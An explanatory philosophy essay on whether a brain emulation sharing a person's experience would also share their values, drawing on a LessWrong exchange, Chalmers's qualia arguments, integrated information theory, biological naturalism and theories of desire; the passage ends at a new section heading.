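# Would a brain emulation with the same experience have the same values as the brain it was copied from?

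## What does it mean to ask whether an emulation has the same values?

A brain emulation is a computer model that behaves like a particular brain because it reproduces that brain's inner workings. The usual proposal, often called "uploading", is to scan a brain's structure in fine detail and run a software model built from the scan. Nobody has done this with a human brain. If somebody did it well, the emulation would have the memories, habits and opinions of the person whose brain was scanned (the original), but no biological body. People disagree about whether it would also care about the same things as the original.

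Two broad surveys of the technology don't address the dispute. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports that the workshop behind the roadmap avoided philosophical issues such as identity and ethics. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) sets aside consciousness and "personality preservation". A short argument from an internet comment thread is a better starting point.

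### The quadriplegic, the cocaine and the engine

In January 2024 Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, published "Four visions of Transformative AI success" on the forum LessWrong, comparing several pictures of a good future with very powerful AI. One route to such a future is to emulate "unusually decent and upstanding humans" and then make the emulations more capable. Byrnes reasoned that if those humans can make good decisions, their emulations can make the same ones, but this holds only if the emulations keep the humans' values.

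A commenter objected that love, caring and family are "part and parcel of the biological body", and that digital minds would not keep them under very different pressures. Byrnes replied that lifelong quadriplegics can love, and that if someone replaced a quadriplegic's brain with a perfect emulation that had similar but digital input and output channels, the emulation would surely still love. Byrnes argued that a perfect emulation of Byrnes's own brain would likewise surely have Byrnes's values.

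The commenter said no, for two reasons. First, a living creature that wants comfort and dies easily has a use for love, because love gets it looked after, while a digital copy of its brain would have other concerns, such as switching to a different body. Second, surroundings can change the values of an identical brain. A copy's values would shift if it were kept on a steady drip of cocaine, kept permanently drunk, or settled among cannibals instead of Shakers (a celibate Christian sect).

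Byrnes was baffled that the commenter had brought up drugs. Cocaine and alcohol work by changing how the brain functions, Byrnes argued, so their effects are evidence that the mind does come from the brain. Byrnes compared the commenter's argument to denying that torque comes from a car's engine because an engine thrown into the sea no longer delivers the same torque. The commenter thought this comparison supported the opposite view, since torque does depend on where the engine is, just as a mind depends on where the brain is. Byrnes had already promised not to continue the discussion, and their exchange ended there.

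Byrnes is right about the drugs. Cocaine changes how a brain's circuits respond, so a brain on cocaine is not an identical brain with new inputs. A perfect emulation of the sober brain would change in the same way if its operators emulated the drug as well. How far chemistry and the rest of the body set a person's values is an empirical question, and there is a good deal of evidence on it. Culture is harder to dismiss, because it reaches a brain through the eyes and ears over years, and an emulation would have some counterpart of these.

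The example of the quadriplegic shows that love does not require a body that moves at will, but not that love can exist without a body. Someone who cannot move below the neck still has a heartbeat, hormones and hunger, and will still die. In Byrnes's version, even the emulation seems to keep the quadriplegic's body.

### Emulation and simulation

Much of the argument depends on the meaning of "emulation", a word people often use interchangeably with "simulation". Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish the two. A simulation gives the same outputs as its target from the same inputs and starting conditions, by any method. An emulation must produce those outputs through the same internal chain of causes, at some chosen level of biological detail.

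Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. It can imitate the diarist's style and repeat their views. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make something up, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that there is none. The same problem applies to values. The model may write movingly about the diarist's sister, but that doesn't show whether it would choose as the diarist would if she needed a kidney, because a diary contains far too little information to identify whatever in the diarist's brain would have decided the choice.

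Sandberg and Bostrom, from whom the distinction comes, also give it in symbols. Let x(t) be the state of a system at time t, and I its inputs. The state changes by a rule f, and a second rule g turns the state into outputs O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

Another system, with its own rules F and G, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives nearly the same outputs. It is an emulation if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This extra condition excludes systems that match the first only because G was chosen cleverly.

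A recent case shows why this condition matters. In March 2026 a video spread online of a virtual fruit fly that walks towards food, stops to groom itself, then eats. Viral posts called it an upload. According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), a simplified model of about 140,000 fly neurons supplies a handful of signals for things like turning and speed, and separate controllers, which engineers had trained to imitate real flies, turn those signals into leg movements. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) argues that a body like this can make almost anything look like a fly, including the output of a random generator. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, much of the resemblance came from G. The same could be true of a digital person who said all the right things about love.

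The Stanford Digital Brain Project is also a simulation rather than an emulation. It plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people (*Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human*, The Transmitter, 2026). Such a model learns to reproduce recordings without rebuilding any particular person's wiring.

A human emulation is a long way off. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses is about one cubic millimetre, which Zanichelli and colleagues put at 0.00007% of the whole. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, reported in May 2026 that full emulations of a fruit fly and a larval zebrafish could come in three to eight years, and a human one probably in a few decades. The roadmap in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) places a functional digital twin of the human brain and peripheral nerves twenty years away.

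The "perfect emulation" in the LessWrong thread is perfect by assumption. Real emulations would vary in how faithful they are. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate measurement, so a model can qualify as an emulation and still be a poor one. Assuming a perfect copy leaves open which details a copy would need before it carried a person's values.

### What counts as a value

A value here means a lasting tendency to care about something, such as devotion to a brother but not a craving for crisps. Values show in choices, feelings, attention and judgement.

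Philosophers have stricter accounts of valuing. According to Samuel Scheffler, someone who values a thing for its own sake believes it is good, is open to various feelings about it depending on the circumstances, regards those feelings as fitting, and treats facts about it as reasons when deciding what to do. Not everyone accepts that valuing a thing requires believing it is good. A man may sincerely think his late father's stamp collection is worthless and still be unable to part with it, and it seems odd to insist that he does not value it. Under the looser definition, judgement is only one sign of valuing among several, so he can still count as valuing the collection.

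A value is a tendency, so it covers situations that have not come up. A mother who reads a novel while her child sleeps will drive through the night when the child is ill, and she loves the child just as much in both cases. An emulation could therefore have every one of the original's values and still act quite differently, if its circumstances were quite different.

This helps explain the engine example. An engine in the sea delivers no useful torque. If someone hauls it out quickly, dries it and repairs the damage, it may run as before, but after a year in the water it will be beyond repair. The sea first stops the engine from running, and later destroys its ability to run. Similarly, when people say a mind's values would be different in a strange place, they may mean that the place would change those values, or only that it would stop the mind from acting on them, which is not a change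 of values.

Tenen, writing in *The Journal of Ethics*, calls it standard to distinguish valuing something for its own sake from valuing it for the sake of other things, and notes that one can do both at once. Philosophers call these final and instrumental values. The commenter's first reason, that love is useful to a creature in need of care, is strongest when applied to instrumental values. If someone is kind to the neighbours only because they bring soup, an emulation of that person that needs no soup has lost its reason to be kind. But usefulness may explain why humans came to love at all without being any particular parent's reason for loving, and a parent who loves a daughter for her own sake still has that reason after they no longer need care.

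None of this settles whether it would be wrong to hurt or delete the emulation. An emulation of a cruel man might have exactly his cruel values, and it could still be wrong to torture it. Someone else might hold that a digital copy feels nothing and so has no moral claim on anyone, while granting that it pursues exactly the original's aims. The commenter in the thread conflated values with moral worth when they called digital copying the equivalent of "a shadowy undead mockery". That phrase is a judgment about the copy's worth, and it is little evidence of whether the copy would look after its sister.

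### The same experience in a different situation

Byrnes's opponents can accept that the emulation starts with the right memories. They object to its embodied situation, meaning the body a mind has or seems to have, its bodily signals and needs, and the physical and social surroundings it acts in. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap has chapters on simulating a body and an environment, including smell and taste. But an emulation's situation would still differ from the original's in some way, if only because it runs on a computer. So people ask whether a mind with the same experience in a different situation would have the same values, which could mean at least three things.

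They could mean that the difference is hidden from the emulation. It runs in a data centre, but a virtual body supplies every itch, heartbeat and pang of hunger, and a virtual world supplies the rest. In the strictest version, this world copies the original's actual day, including every conversation. The emulation believes that it is made of flesh and will die, because the original believes so. This would be hard to engineer. Zanichelli and colleagues note that a proper embodiment has to feed in body-wide signals such as hormones, as well as light and sound. But if it worked, the commenter's reasons would no longer apply, because a mind that expects to die has a mortal's reasons for courage even if the expectation is false. If the emulation's values still differed from the original's, the cause would have to be something the emulation couldn't notice, perhaps what it is made of or which people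 its thoughts are really about.

Or they could mean that the two minds match when the emulation starts and then diverge. "The same experience" then refers to a shared past up to that moment, after which the minds see different rooms and talk to different people. They would diverge even without those differences. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that as few as three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny differences grow into large ones, so no emulation could track its original exactly for long. They ask only that the emulation stay within the range one would expect of the original under the same noise. That is a sensible standard for values too, because a person's own brain is noisy and nobody supposes that a few stray nerve impulses change that person's values.

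The remaining possibility is that the emulation knows it is an emulation and lives as one. Oesterheld's *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations* considers how such a life might affect its values, drawing mostly on the economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016). Most emulations would have no children, which could make them more compassionate towards others. They could control their virtual surroundings well enough to seldom suffer, and might then care less about suffering elsewhere. Because they would have many copies, they might come to think that the group of copies matters morally and the single copy does not.

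Oesterheld thinks arguments of this kind should change anyone's probabilities by "single percentage points at most", and some of them do not describe a change of mind. For example, if employers favour emulations that are content to make short-lived copies of themselves, such emulations will become common without any individual emulation changing its values. An emulation's values could still change as it learns that it can be copied and need not age, and as it goes on learning from a life that no human has led. But its experience would then differ from the original's, so any change in its values would show that new experience can change a mind, which nobody in the thread denied.

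### How both sides could be right

Byrnes specified a perfect emulation with similar channels in and out, so the claim covers the moment of start-up and later moments for as long as the channels carry similar things. The commenter described a being "who doesn't die and doesn't need to reproduce very much", which is an emulation some way into its new life. In Sandberg and Bostrom's formula, Byrnes was talking about the rule f and the starting state, and the commenter was talking about the inputs I. Two systems with the same rule and starting state can end up in very different states if they receive different inputs. An emulation could therefore wake with all of the original's values and lose some of them later, in which case Byrnes and the commenter would each be right about the part they were discussing.

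Both of them nearly conceded this. Byrnes was confident that one could build a digital mind with nothing like human values. The commenter, when asked in effect whether a digital mind could have human values, said "perhaps" it could, if someone replicated all the biological conditions.

The two views may still conflict, because the commenter wrote that a digital copy of the same brain would have "immediately" different concerns. If that means different final values in the first instant, it contradicts Byrnes, and it is hard to see what could have changed them, since the copy has had no time to learn anything. If it means different plans, it is plausible and consistent with Byrnes's view. Someone who learns that they have a terminal illness may cancel half of next year's plans that same day and still love the same people.

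## Could an emulation have the same experience as the brain it copies?

Byrnes was sure that the emulated quadriplegic would still love. Love is partly a feeling, so the emulation would presumably have to feel something close to what the quadriplegic felt before. Many philosophers and neuroscientists doubt that it would. A simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet, and for much the same reason a simulated brain might not be conscious.

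Two minds have subjective identity over a period if everything feels the same to both throughout it. An emulation and its original would soon diverge, so the question is whether they could have subjective identity when the emulation starts and for as long afterwards as their inputs match.

The best-known argument that an emulation could have the same experience as the brain it copies comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks.) Chalmers claims that functional duplicates have exactly the same experiences. Functional duplicates are systems whose parts affect one another in the same pattern, whatever the parts are made of. A description of a brain's pattern lists its components, the states each can be in, and the rules by which each component's next state depends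 on the others and on the inputs. A silicon system is a duplicate if it has a part for each component and its parts follow the same rules. Chalmers wants the description to be detailed enough to determine everything the system would do, and thinks the level of neurons is probably detailed enough. The two systems must also be in matching states at the time, since a system that is asleep does not share the experience of a duplicate that is awake.

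### One neuron at a time

Suppose that Chalmers is wrong, and that a silicon duplicate of a man called Dave would feel nothing. A surgeon replaces one of Dave's neurons with a chip that does the same job. Tiny converters translate between the chip's digital signals and the brain's electrical and chemical ones, so the neighbouring neurons receive the same signals the original neuron would have sent. The surgeon then replaces a neuron next to the chip and removes the converters between the two chips, which can now exchange digital signals directly. The surgeon repeats this step until no neurons remain. Chalmers calls the final system Robot. It has the same kind of body as Dave, and at every stage the patient says and does exactly what Dave would have said and done.

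Dave is conscious and we are supposing that Robot is not, so experience must either vanish at a single step or fade over many. If it vanishes at a single step, swapping one neuron for a chip and back again would turn a whole field of vivid experience off and on. Chalmers thinks this very unlikely, because no known fundamental law of nature contains such jumps, and any particular neuron would be an arbitrary place for one.

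If experience fades across the series, someone in the middle has faded experience. Chalmers calls him Joe and imagines him at a basketball game. Joe sees tepid pink where Dave would see bright red and yellow uniforms. He hears the roar of the crowd as a distant rumble, and he feels a twinge where Dave would have a throbbing headache. But Joe's brain has the same organisation as Dave's, so he still admires the bright colours and complains about the noise. He also believes what he says, if beliefs depend on how a brain functions. Joe would then be conscious and thinking clearly, but wrong about nearly everything he feels. Chalmers finds it much more plausible that experience doesn't fade, in which case Robot is conscious too.

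This argument assumes that a conscious, rational person whose mind is working properly can tell roughly what their own experience is like. Chalmers presents this as an observation about people. Joe could exist without contradiction, so the conclusion is about how nature works, and Chalmers does not call it a proof.

The philosopher John Searle imagined the operation differently. In his version, the patient realises that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly report seeing a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's head could produce this horror. The remaining neurons are doing what they would do in someone enjoying the game, and Searle would be unlikely to attribute the horror to the chips. Chalmers's reply is good unless thoughts can change while everything the brain does stays the same.

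People with Anton syndrome, who are blind but insist that they can see, are a harder case for the premise. Chalmers answers that their reasoning is impaired and Joe's is not. Ned Block objected in 2023 that Joe is impaired too, because his introspection is repeatedly wrong. Chalmers can reply that Joe must be healthy because he functions just as Dave does, but that assumes only function matters, which is the point in dispute. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, agrees that the premise needs better support, though he would not be surprised if someone found it.

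Mogensen's own objection doesn't challenge the premise, only the claim that Joe is a counterexample to it. If admirers replaced a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, a speck at a time, it would at some point become unclear whether there was still a bronze of Aristotle on the pedestal, but there would never be a bronze of anybody else. Similarly, if experience is by nature a pattern of brain activity, then halfway through the operation it is unclear whether the mixture of neurons and chips still counts as a brain, and so whether Dave's vivid experience is still there. But no dimmer experience ever replaces it, so there is never anyone who is both definitely conscious and definitely mistaken.

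The surgeon could create a problem for this by replacing all the visual neurons first. We would then expect Joe to hear the crowd but see nothing, without noticing that his sight is gone. Mogensen avoids that result by assuming that the brain areas that process sound produce experience only as part of a brain-wide pattern. Replacing the visual neurons would then put all of Joe's experience in doubt at once, including his hearing.

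Mogensen admits that both assumptions, about borderline consciousness and about brain-wide patterns, are controversial. He defends the first by pointing out that evolution led from single cells to humans by small steps, which makes a sharp line between conscious and unconscious life hard to believe. The larger limitation is that his reply shows only that people who already think experience is biological by nature, as a bronze statue is bronze by nature, can keep that view without absurdity. It gives nobody else a reason to adopt the view, and for an undecided person, Joe's case is still some evidence that Robot would be conscious.

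### The switch

Robot might be conscious but see blue where Dave sees red. The fading case does not rule this out, because people in the middle of the series would see vivid, distinct colours that were just different from Dave's, so they need not be mistaken about anything.

Chalmers has another case for this possibility. If Dave sees red and Robot sees blue, then somewhere in the series there are two systems that differ in at most a tenth of the brain and see noticeably different colours, because nobody could get from red to blue in ten unnoticeable steps. The surgeon builds that tenth in silicon and installs it as a backup beside the neural circuit that does the same work, with a switch between them. While the patient looks at an apple, the surgeon flips the switch and the apple changes from red to blue for the patient, then flips it back and the red returns. The patient doesn't notice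 either change, because the rest of the brain receives the same signals from both circuits.

Here Chalmers assumes that an attentive, rational person can notice a large change in their own experience. He adds that anyone who rejects this assumption has no good answer to the suggestion that the colours we experience keep changing all day without our noticing, as molecules in our neurons come and go.

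Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998), in *Let’s Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers’ Dancing Qualia Argument*, reply that Chalmers confuses a change in experience with an experience of change. The set-up guarantees only that the patient's experience differs before and after the flip. To notice the difference, the patient would have to compare the apple now with the apple as remembered, and remembering how something looked probably uses some of the same visual circuits as seeing it. After the flip those circuits are silicon, so the patient would both see the apple as blue and remember it as blue, and would not notice a change.

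They also describe a switch that replaces the whole brain with a silicon copy and destroys the original. The copy clearly has no access to the old brain's experiences, and they argue that the same is true when a switch replaces a single circuit. This version is less persuasive. Chalmers had limited the swap to about a tenth of the brain because, if half were swapped, someone could fairly say that flipping the switch creates a new person with no earlier experience to compare.

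The point about memory is harder to answer, because it works for a small circuit. It implies that the patient misremembers what the apple looked like a second ago, although no memory test would find a fault. That is odd, but less odd than being wrong about the colour one is looking at. According to Mogensen, Chalmers at first thought the switch was the more powerful case but now prefers the fading one.

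The switch leaves open two possibilities that matter particularly for emulations. It does not directly exclude an effect of speed on experience, because a circuit that runs much faster or slower than the brain around it can't be swapped in. It also does not exclude an effect of a system's past, and an emulation has a very different physical past from a brain. Chalmers considers both effects possible but arbitrary. Overall, there is a fairly good argument that a functional duplicate would have rich experience, and a weaker one that its experience would be the same as the original's.

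### When the chips become a program

The surgeon's chips sit where the neurons sat, but an emulation would more likely be a program on a conventional computer, in which far fewer processors than neurons work through the neurons' states in turn. Chalmers thinks this makes no difference to the experience. He imagines replacing the neurons with tiny people, who then take over each other's tasks until one person does all the work from written records. In Chalmers (2014), *Mind Uploading*, he imagines moving the work of each neuron to a computer by radio, and reaches the same conclusion.

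Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, identifies an experience with the structure of causes and effects that a physical system has within itself. On this theory, whether an emulation has the same experience as the brain depends on the causal structure of the computer running it. A quantity called Φ (phi) measures how much of a system's causal structure is lost if one treats the system as separate parts. If nothing is lost, the system as a whole has no experience, however intelligently it behaves.

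Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, applied the theory to simple systems, each paired with a basic computer that simulates it perfectly. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) describes one such case, in which a computer of 117 logic gates simulates four gates that form a small integrated whole. The computer as a whole has no integrated information. Some clusters of its gates have a little, but they would have the same amount whatever the computer was simulating. Findlay and colleagues conclude that a computer could possibly simulate every neuron in a person's brain without replicating the person's experience.

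This objection is to the computer's physical layout, not to silicon itself. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI*, the properties that matter on this theory are neither computational nor distinctively biological. Replacing Dave's neurons one by one with chips that kept the same connections might therefore preserve his experience, which would disappear only when an ordinary processor took over the work. An emulation on hardware wired like the brain could avoid the objection.

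Critics have used Chalmers's cases to argue against integrated information theory. *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018) argues that if integrated information can change while function stays the same, a person's experience could change greatly without the person being able to notice. Defenders of the theory can accept this conclusion. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) maintains that first-person experience backs up healthy adults' reports, but not those of a system with substituted parts. On this view, researchers should test a theory on people, whose reports deserve trust, and then apply it to machines. This procedure is sensible, but nobody can check whether the theory's results for machines are correct.

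A more direct reply comes from Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*. They agree with Tononi that behaviour is not enough and that experience must depend on a system's own causal organisation. Their example has two internal variables, x and y, each 0 or 1, and an input u:

x(t+1) = y(t), y(t+1) = x(t) XOR u(t)

The output is x, and XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two terms is 1. A long enough table could list the right output for every series of inputs. But suppose that x, y and u are all 0 and somebody directly sets y to 1. The original's output starts to alternate between 0 and 1. The table has no y to set, but a program that stores x and y in two memory registers can be changed in the same way, and it responds as the original would. Kanai and Ma count the program as having the original's organisation and the table as only imitating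 the original's behaviour. Their distinction is close to the one between emulation and simulation.

They then prove that if experience depends only on this kind of organisation, systems that share the organisation share the experience. They acknowledge that the proof is almost immediate. The substantive claim is the assumption that experience depends only on this organisation. They also give a version for imperfect copies. If a small difference in organisation changes experience by at most L times as much, then a copy whose organisation differs from the original's by less than ε has an experience that differs by less than Lε.

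Kanai and Ma's disagreement with integrated information theory is about which parts of a computer to count as units. Tononi's side analyses the hardware. Kanai and Ma think the units could be combinations of hardware elements, which might better capture the program's organisation. The theory also has a rule, called exclusion, that a system can have experience at only one level of description. If that rule is true, the chips that run a simulated brain may prevent it from having experience. Kanai and Ma say the answer for simulations depends on this rule, but they do not claim that the rule is false.

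### A living body, or the signals of one

The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, which keep themselves alive by regulating their own bodies. This is much closer to what the commenter in Byrnes's thread had in mind. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the philosopher Thomas Nagel holds a related view, that because brains and chips differ physically, reproducing what a brain does is not the same as reproducing what it experiences.

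In October 2026 Seth, Block and Tononi wrote *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be* for *Nature*. They mainly target language models, and argue that intelligence alone is not enough for experience. This argument does not count against an emulation, which would share more than intelligence with a person because it would copy the organisation of a conscious brain.

Seth's view counts against an emulation having the same experience, but how much depends on what a mind needs from a body. A mind may need only the body's signals, which a simulated body could supply. Chalmers's uploads have a physical or virtual body from the start, and Kanai and Ma are willing to treat brain, body and surroundings as one system and copy all of it. But a mind may need a living body, one that burns fuel, repairs itself and decays if it stops. If so, an emulation with only a virtual body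 would feel nothing, however good the body's signals, because a virtual body does none of these things.

Some of the evidence for the stronger claim supports only the weaker one. According to the page for Alex O'Connor's 2026 interview with Seth, *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, some neurons interact with metabolism, so a complete simulation of a brain would have to simulate metabolism too. This is a reason to include metabolism in the model, but to show that the model would still feel nothing, Seth would have to show that real metabolism contributes something to experience beyond its effects on what neurons do. Kanai and Ma ask those who think consciousness depends on biology to say what that contribution is. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a sympathetic commentary on Seth, Kleiner writes that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things.

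Seth could answer that a simulated stomach doesn't digest food, yet nobody asks which extra ingredient it lacks. Chalmers accepts that simulating some things, such as wetness, doesn't produce them, but points out that a simulated computer really is a computer. They disagree about whether experience is more like digestion or computation.

Chalmers's method of gradual replacement can also be applied to the body. Surgeons could replace the heart with a pump, then the gut and the glands, each time with a device that sends the brain the signals it would have received. If living organs were essential to experience, it would have to fade at some stage, while the patient went on complaining of hunger and a pounding heart. Seth can accept that result, as he can accept Joe's case, but it is no easier to believe. He also thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more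 brain-like or life-like. An emulation is organised very much like a brain but made of entirely different material, so it is not obvious how plausible its consciousness would be on his view.

### The same experience without being the same mind

Cappuccio (2017), in *Mind-upload. The ultimate challenge to the embodied mind theory*, argues that the embodied theory of mind conflicts with belief in uploading mainly over the identity of minds, and that whether consciousness can be implemented artificially is secondary. People who believe in uploading think that a particular mind can move from one material vessel to another. The embodied theory holds that a body is part of what makes a mind the mind it is, which implies that a mind's identity depends on its physical constituents.

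An embodied theorist could therefore deny that the emulation is the same person as the original and still allow that it feels exactly as the original does. Chalmers also separates identity from experience. A molecule-for-molecule twin of Chalmers would have all his conscious states, but Chalmers would still die if he were killed. An emulation's values can be compared with the original's even if the two are different people.

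In *My Brain, My Mind, and I*, Hauskeller (2012) complains that people assume a functional copy would have the same experience, and says we would have to build one and see. But a perfect emulation would report the same experience whether or not it had any. Chalmers made this point about the switch when he said there was no need to run the experiment because everybody knows what the patient will say.

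We can discuss the disagreement about values without settling this question. Suppose that an emulation can have the same experience as its original, from start-up and for as long as their inputs match, with a simulated body if it needs one. If its values could still differ, missing feelings would not explain the difference. An emulation that felt nothing might also have values in some sense, but Byrnes's claim is easiest to test on one that feels everything the original feels.

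## Does having the same experience mean having the same values?

An emulation can have the same experience as its original for some time and still have different values. Love and loyalty are partly feelings, but people also care about many things that they are not thinking about at the moment.

Imagine two men, Martin and Paul, who each spend an hour in an armchair by a window. Their rooms are identical, the same rain falls on similar gardens, and each man drinks tea and wonders whether to paint the fence. Everything about the hour feels the same to both of them. That evening, a newspaper offers each man fifty thousand pounds for a secret that an old friend told him in confidence. Martin sells the secret and Paul refuses.

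While he was watching the rain, Martin was already someone who would sell a friend's secret, since nothing that happened between the tea and the phone call made him disloyal. Values cover situations that have not come up, so he and Paul already had different ones. Neither man thought about his friend during the hour, so this difference did not affect how the hour felt.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) calls wants of this kind standing desires, meaning desires that are playing no part in someone's thoughts or behaviour at the moment. Desires that are playing a part are called occurrent. Some philosophers think that only occurrent desires are real and that a standing desire is just a disposition to produce them. Even if they are right, Martin and Paul would still differ in their dispositions.

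### Three theories of desire

Philosophers disagree about what it is to want something. Someone who wants tea will usually try to get some, enjoy the thought of it, and learn to repeat whatever got them tea last time. The three main theories each define wanting by a different one of these effects.

The most widely held theory explains wanting in terms of action. Janet wants a mango if she is disposed to do whatever she believes is likely to get her one, such as going to the fridge or the shop. She need not actually do any of it, since she might be asleep or want something else more. Because the theory refers to her beliefs, it doesn't count mere tics as desires, such as a tendency to stutter. But the philosopher Dennis Stampe found a case that it wrongly counts as a desire. A nervous tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will cause a double fault may become disposed to serve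 that way, without wanting to double-fault.

If wanting is a disposition to act, two minds with the same experience can want different things, because a disposition need not feel like anything until something triggers it. Wanting in this sense does not require a working body. Milligan (2007) points out in *Whimsical Desires* that paralysed people keep their dispositions to act, and that this is partly why paralysis is frustrating. So on this theory, Byrnes's quadriplegic can want things, and so can an emulation without limbs.

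Galen Strawson invented the Weather Watchers in 1994 to show that wanting does not require even a disposition to act. In his description, which Smithies quotes in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, they are intelligent creatures, rooted to the surface of their planet, who have emotions and beliefs and take a profound interest in the local weather. Their bodies cannot produce any behaviour, and they have no dispositions to behave. If one Weather Watcher longs for sun and its neighbour longs for rain, they want different things although neither is disposed to do anything, so wanting cannot consist in a disposition to act.

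A defender of the action-based theory will say that the first creature would bring about sunshine if it could. According to Milligan, Strawson answers that the conditions that trigger a disposition cannot include turning something into an agent. Otherwise a heap of chemicals would already be disposed to applaud at the end of an opera, because it would applaud if someone first arranged it into an opera lover. This rule is sensible for chemicals, but it is less clear that it applies to a creature that already has thoughts and preferences, since giving a Weather Watcher legs seems more like curing a paralysis than creating an agent.

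We could also keep the theory by broadening what counts as an action. Strawson is talking about public behaviour, but a Weather Watcher might still do things in its head, such as deliberately remembering a sunny day. If these count as actions, it may have dispositions to act.

Milligan gives a more ordinary case, in which a man hopes that his friend's theory about a substance on a distant planet is correct, because he wants the friend's years of work to have been worthwhile. He therefore wants the planet to be a certain way, but he isn't disposed to do anything about it. Together, the two cases make it doubtful that every desire is a disposition to act, although most desires plainly involve one. They also count against a simple version of the idea that caring needs a body, because a Weather Watcher cares about something its body can do nothing about.

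Strawson thinks that wanting is more closely linked to pleasure. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, agrees that the Weather Watchers defeat the action-based theory but questions whether Strawson gives any argument for this claim. Smithies gives several. He starts from Strawson's theory, taking it to say that wanting something means being disposed to feel pleased when you believe it has happened and displeased when you believe it has not. Smithies changes this because some desires disappear as soon as people expect to satisfy them. For example, Charlotte wants to watch an obscure sport again, but only while she is unsure whether she will ever get the chance. She would lose interest if she learned that she would, so she is not disposed to feel pleased about it. But she does feel pleasure when she imagines watching the sport, and Smithies concludes that wanting something means being disposed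 to take pleasure in it when you imagine it.

According to Smithies, one objection in Smith's (1998) reply to Strawson, *Galen Strawson and the Weather Watchers*, is that a pleasure-based theory makes pleasure everyone's only motive. Smithies answers that parents can enjoy looking after their children without doing it for the enjoyment.

This theory ties desire to experience more closely than its rivals do. An occurrent desire is a feeling, so two minds with the same experience have the same occurrent desires. But a standing desire is a disposition to feel something, and two minds can have different dispositions while feeling the same things. Paul would feel sick if he imagined selling his friend's secret, and Martin would not, but neither man imagined it while drinking his tea, so this difference did not show up in what they felt then.

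Some values may affect experience even less. The philosopher Fred Feldman imagined a man who does his duty for its own sake and takes no pleasure in doing it or thinking about it. Smithies says this man has no desire to do his duty and acts only because he believes it is right. Even if that is correct, he surely values doing his duty, since his choices and judgement show his commitment over many years. A pleasure-based theory could therefore be true of desires and still leave out some values.

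The third theory comes from Timothy Schroeder, who later developed it with Nomy Arpaly. Brains learn from reward. When something turns out better than expected, cells that release the chemical dopamine send out a signal that strengthens the habits and thoughts that came before it. Schroeder proposes that to want something is for the brain to treat it as a reward in this kind of learning. In *In Praise of Desire*, Arpaly and Schroeder describe desires for things for their own sake as brain states that often cause impulses and feelings but need not, so neither pleasure nor action is essential to desire. Addiction is some evidence for this, because addicts can badly want a drug that they neither enjoy nor expect to enjoy.

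On Schroeder's theory, desires are never conscious, so having the same experience does not guarantee having the same desires. Two brains could produce the same experience for an hour while being set up to learn from different rewards, and so have different desires. The difference would probably show later, as each brain's habits changed.

There are good reasons to doubt that all desire consists in this. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Three Faces of Desire*, a review of Schroeder's first book on the theory, notes that dopamine cells also respond to novelty and uncertainty, and that 14 percent of those in the midbrain fire in response to unpleasant things such as pain. The reviewer also finds it hard to believe that a hungry child who reaches for a bread roll wants it only as a means to the right level of blood sugar, as Schroeder's account implies. Parkinson's disease damages the dopamine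 system and leaves people less motivated to act. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *In Praise of Desire*, a review of the later book, points out that this evidence may show only that desires need dopamine to lead to action, and that the desires could still be located elsewhere in the brain.

### When the match covers every possible situation

None of the three theories lets us infer Martin's values from a quiet hour. Eighty years of the same experience would be better evidence, because most differences in loyalty between Martin and Paul would have shown up in that time as a temptation, a worry or a daydream. But it's possible that no newspaper ever rang and neither man ever thought of selling the secret. Martin's life would then have felt exactly like Paul's, even though Martin would have sold the secret if a newspaper had rung.

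The only way to exclude this is to require that the two men would feel the same in every possible situation, including the phone call. If Martin would feel tempted and hear himself say yes, and Paul would not, their mental lives are not identical in this wider sense.

With a requirement this strict, identical mental lives include identical values almost by definition. This follows almost immediately on the pleasure-based theory, which says that desires are tendencies to feel certain things. The other two theories need a little more argument. People usually notice what they do, so if two people would act differently, they would nearly always have different experiences. Similarly, if two brains learn from different rewards, the results will feel different in some situation.

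The claim that the same experience means the same values is false for an hour of experience, probably false for a lifetime, and close to trivial for every possible situation. The last version doesn't help anyone find out whether a particular emulation has its original's values, because they would already need to know how the emulation would respond to a bribe or a dying sister to establish that the two would feel the same in every situation.

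Knowing that an emulation is a functional duplicate that started in the original's state is a better reason to expect the same values than knowing that its experience matches. Such a duplicate would respond to any input as the original would and, if Chalmers's replacement arguments work, feel the same too. Byrnes's perfect emulation would therefore wake up with all the original's tendencies, including those that nothing has yet triggered. It would have them because it works the same way as the original, which would also be why its experience matches. An imperfect emulation of Paul could have a first day that felt exactly as it would have felt to Paul and still sell the secret the next day.

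### Wishes that are about something because of how they feel

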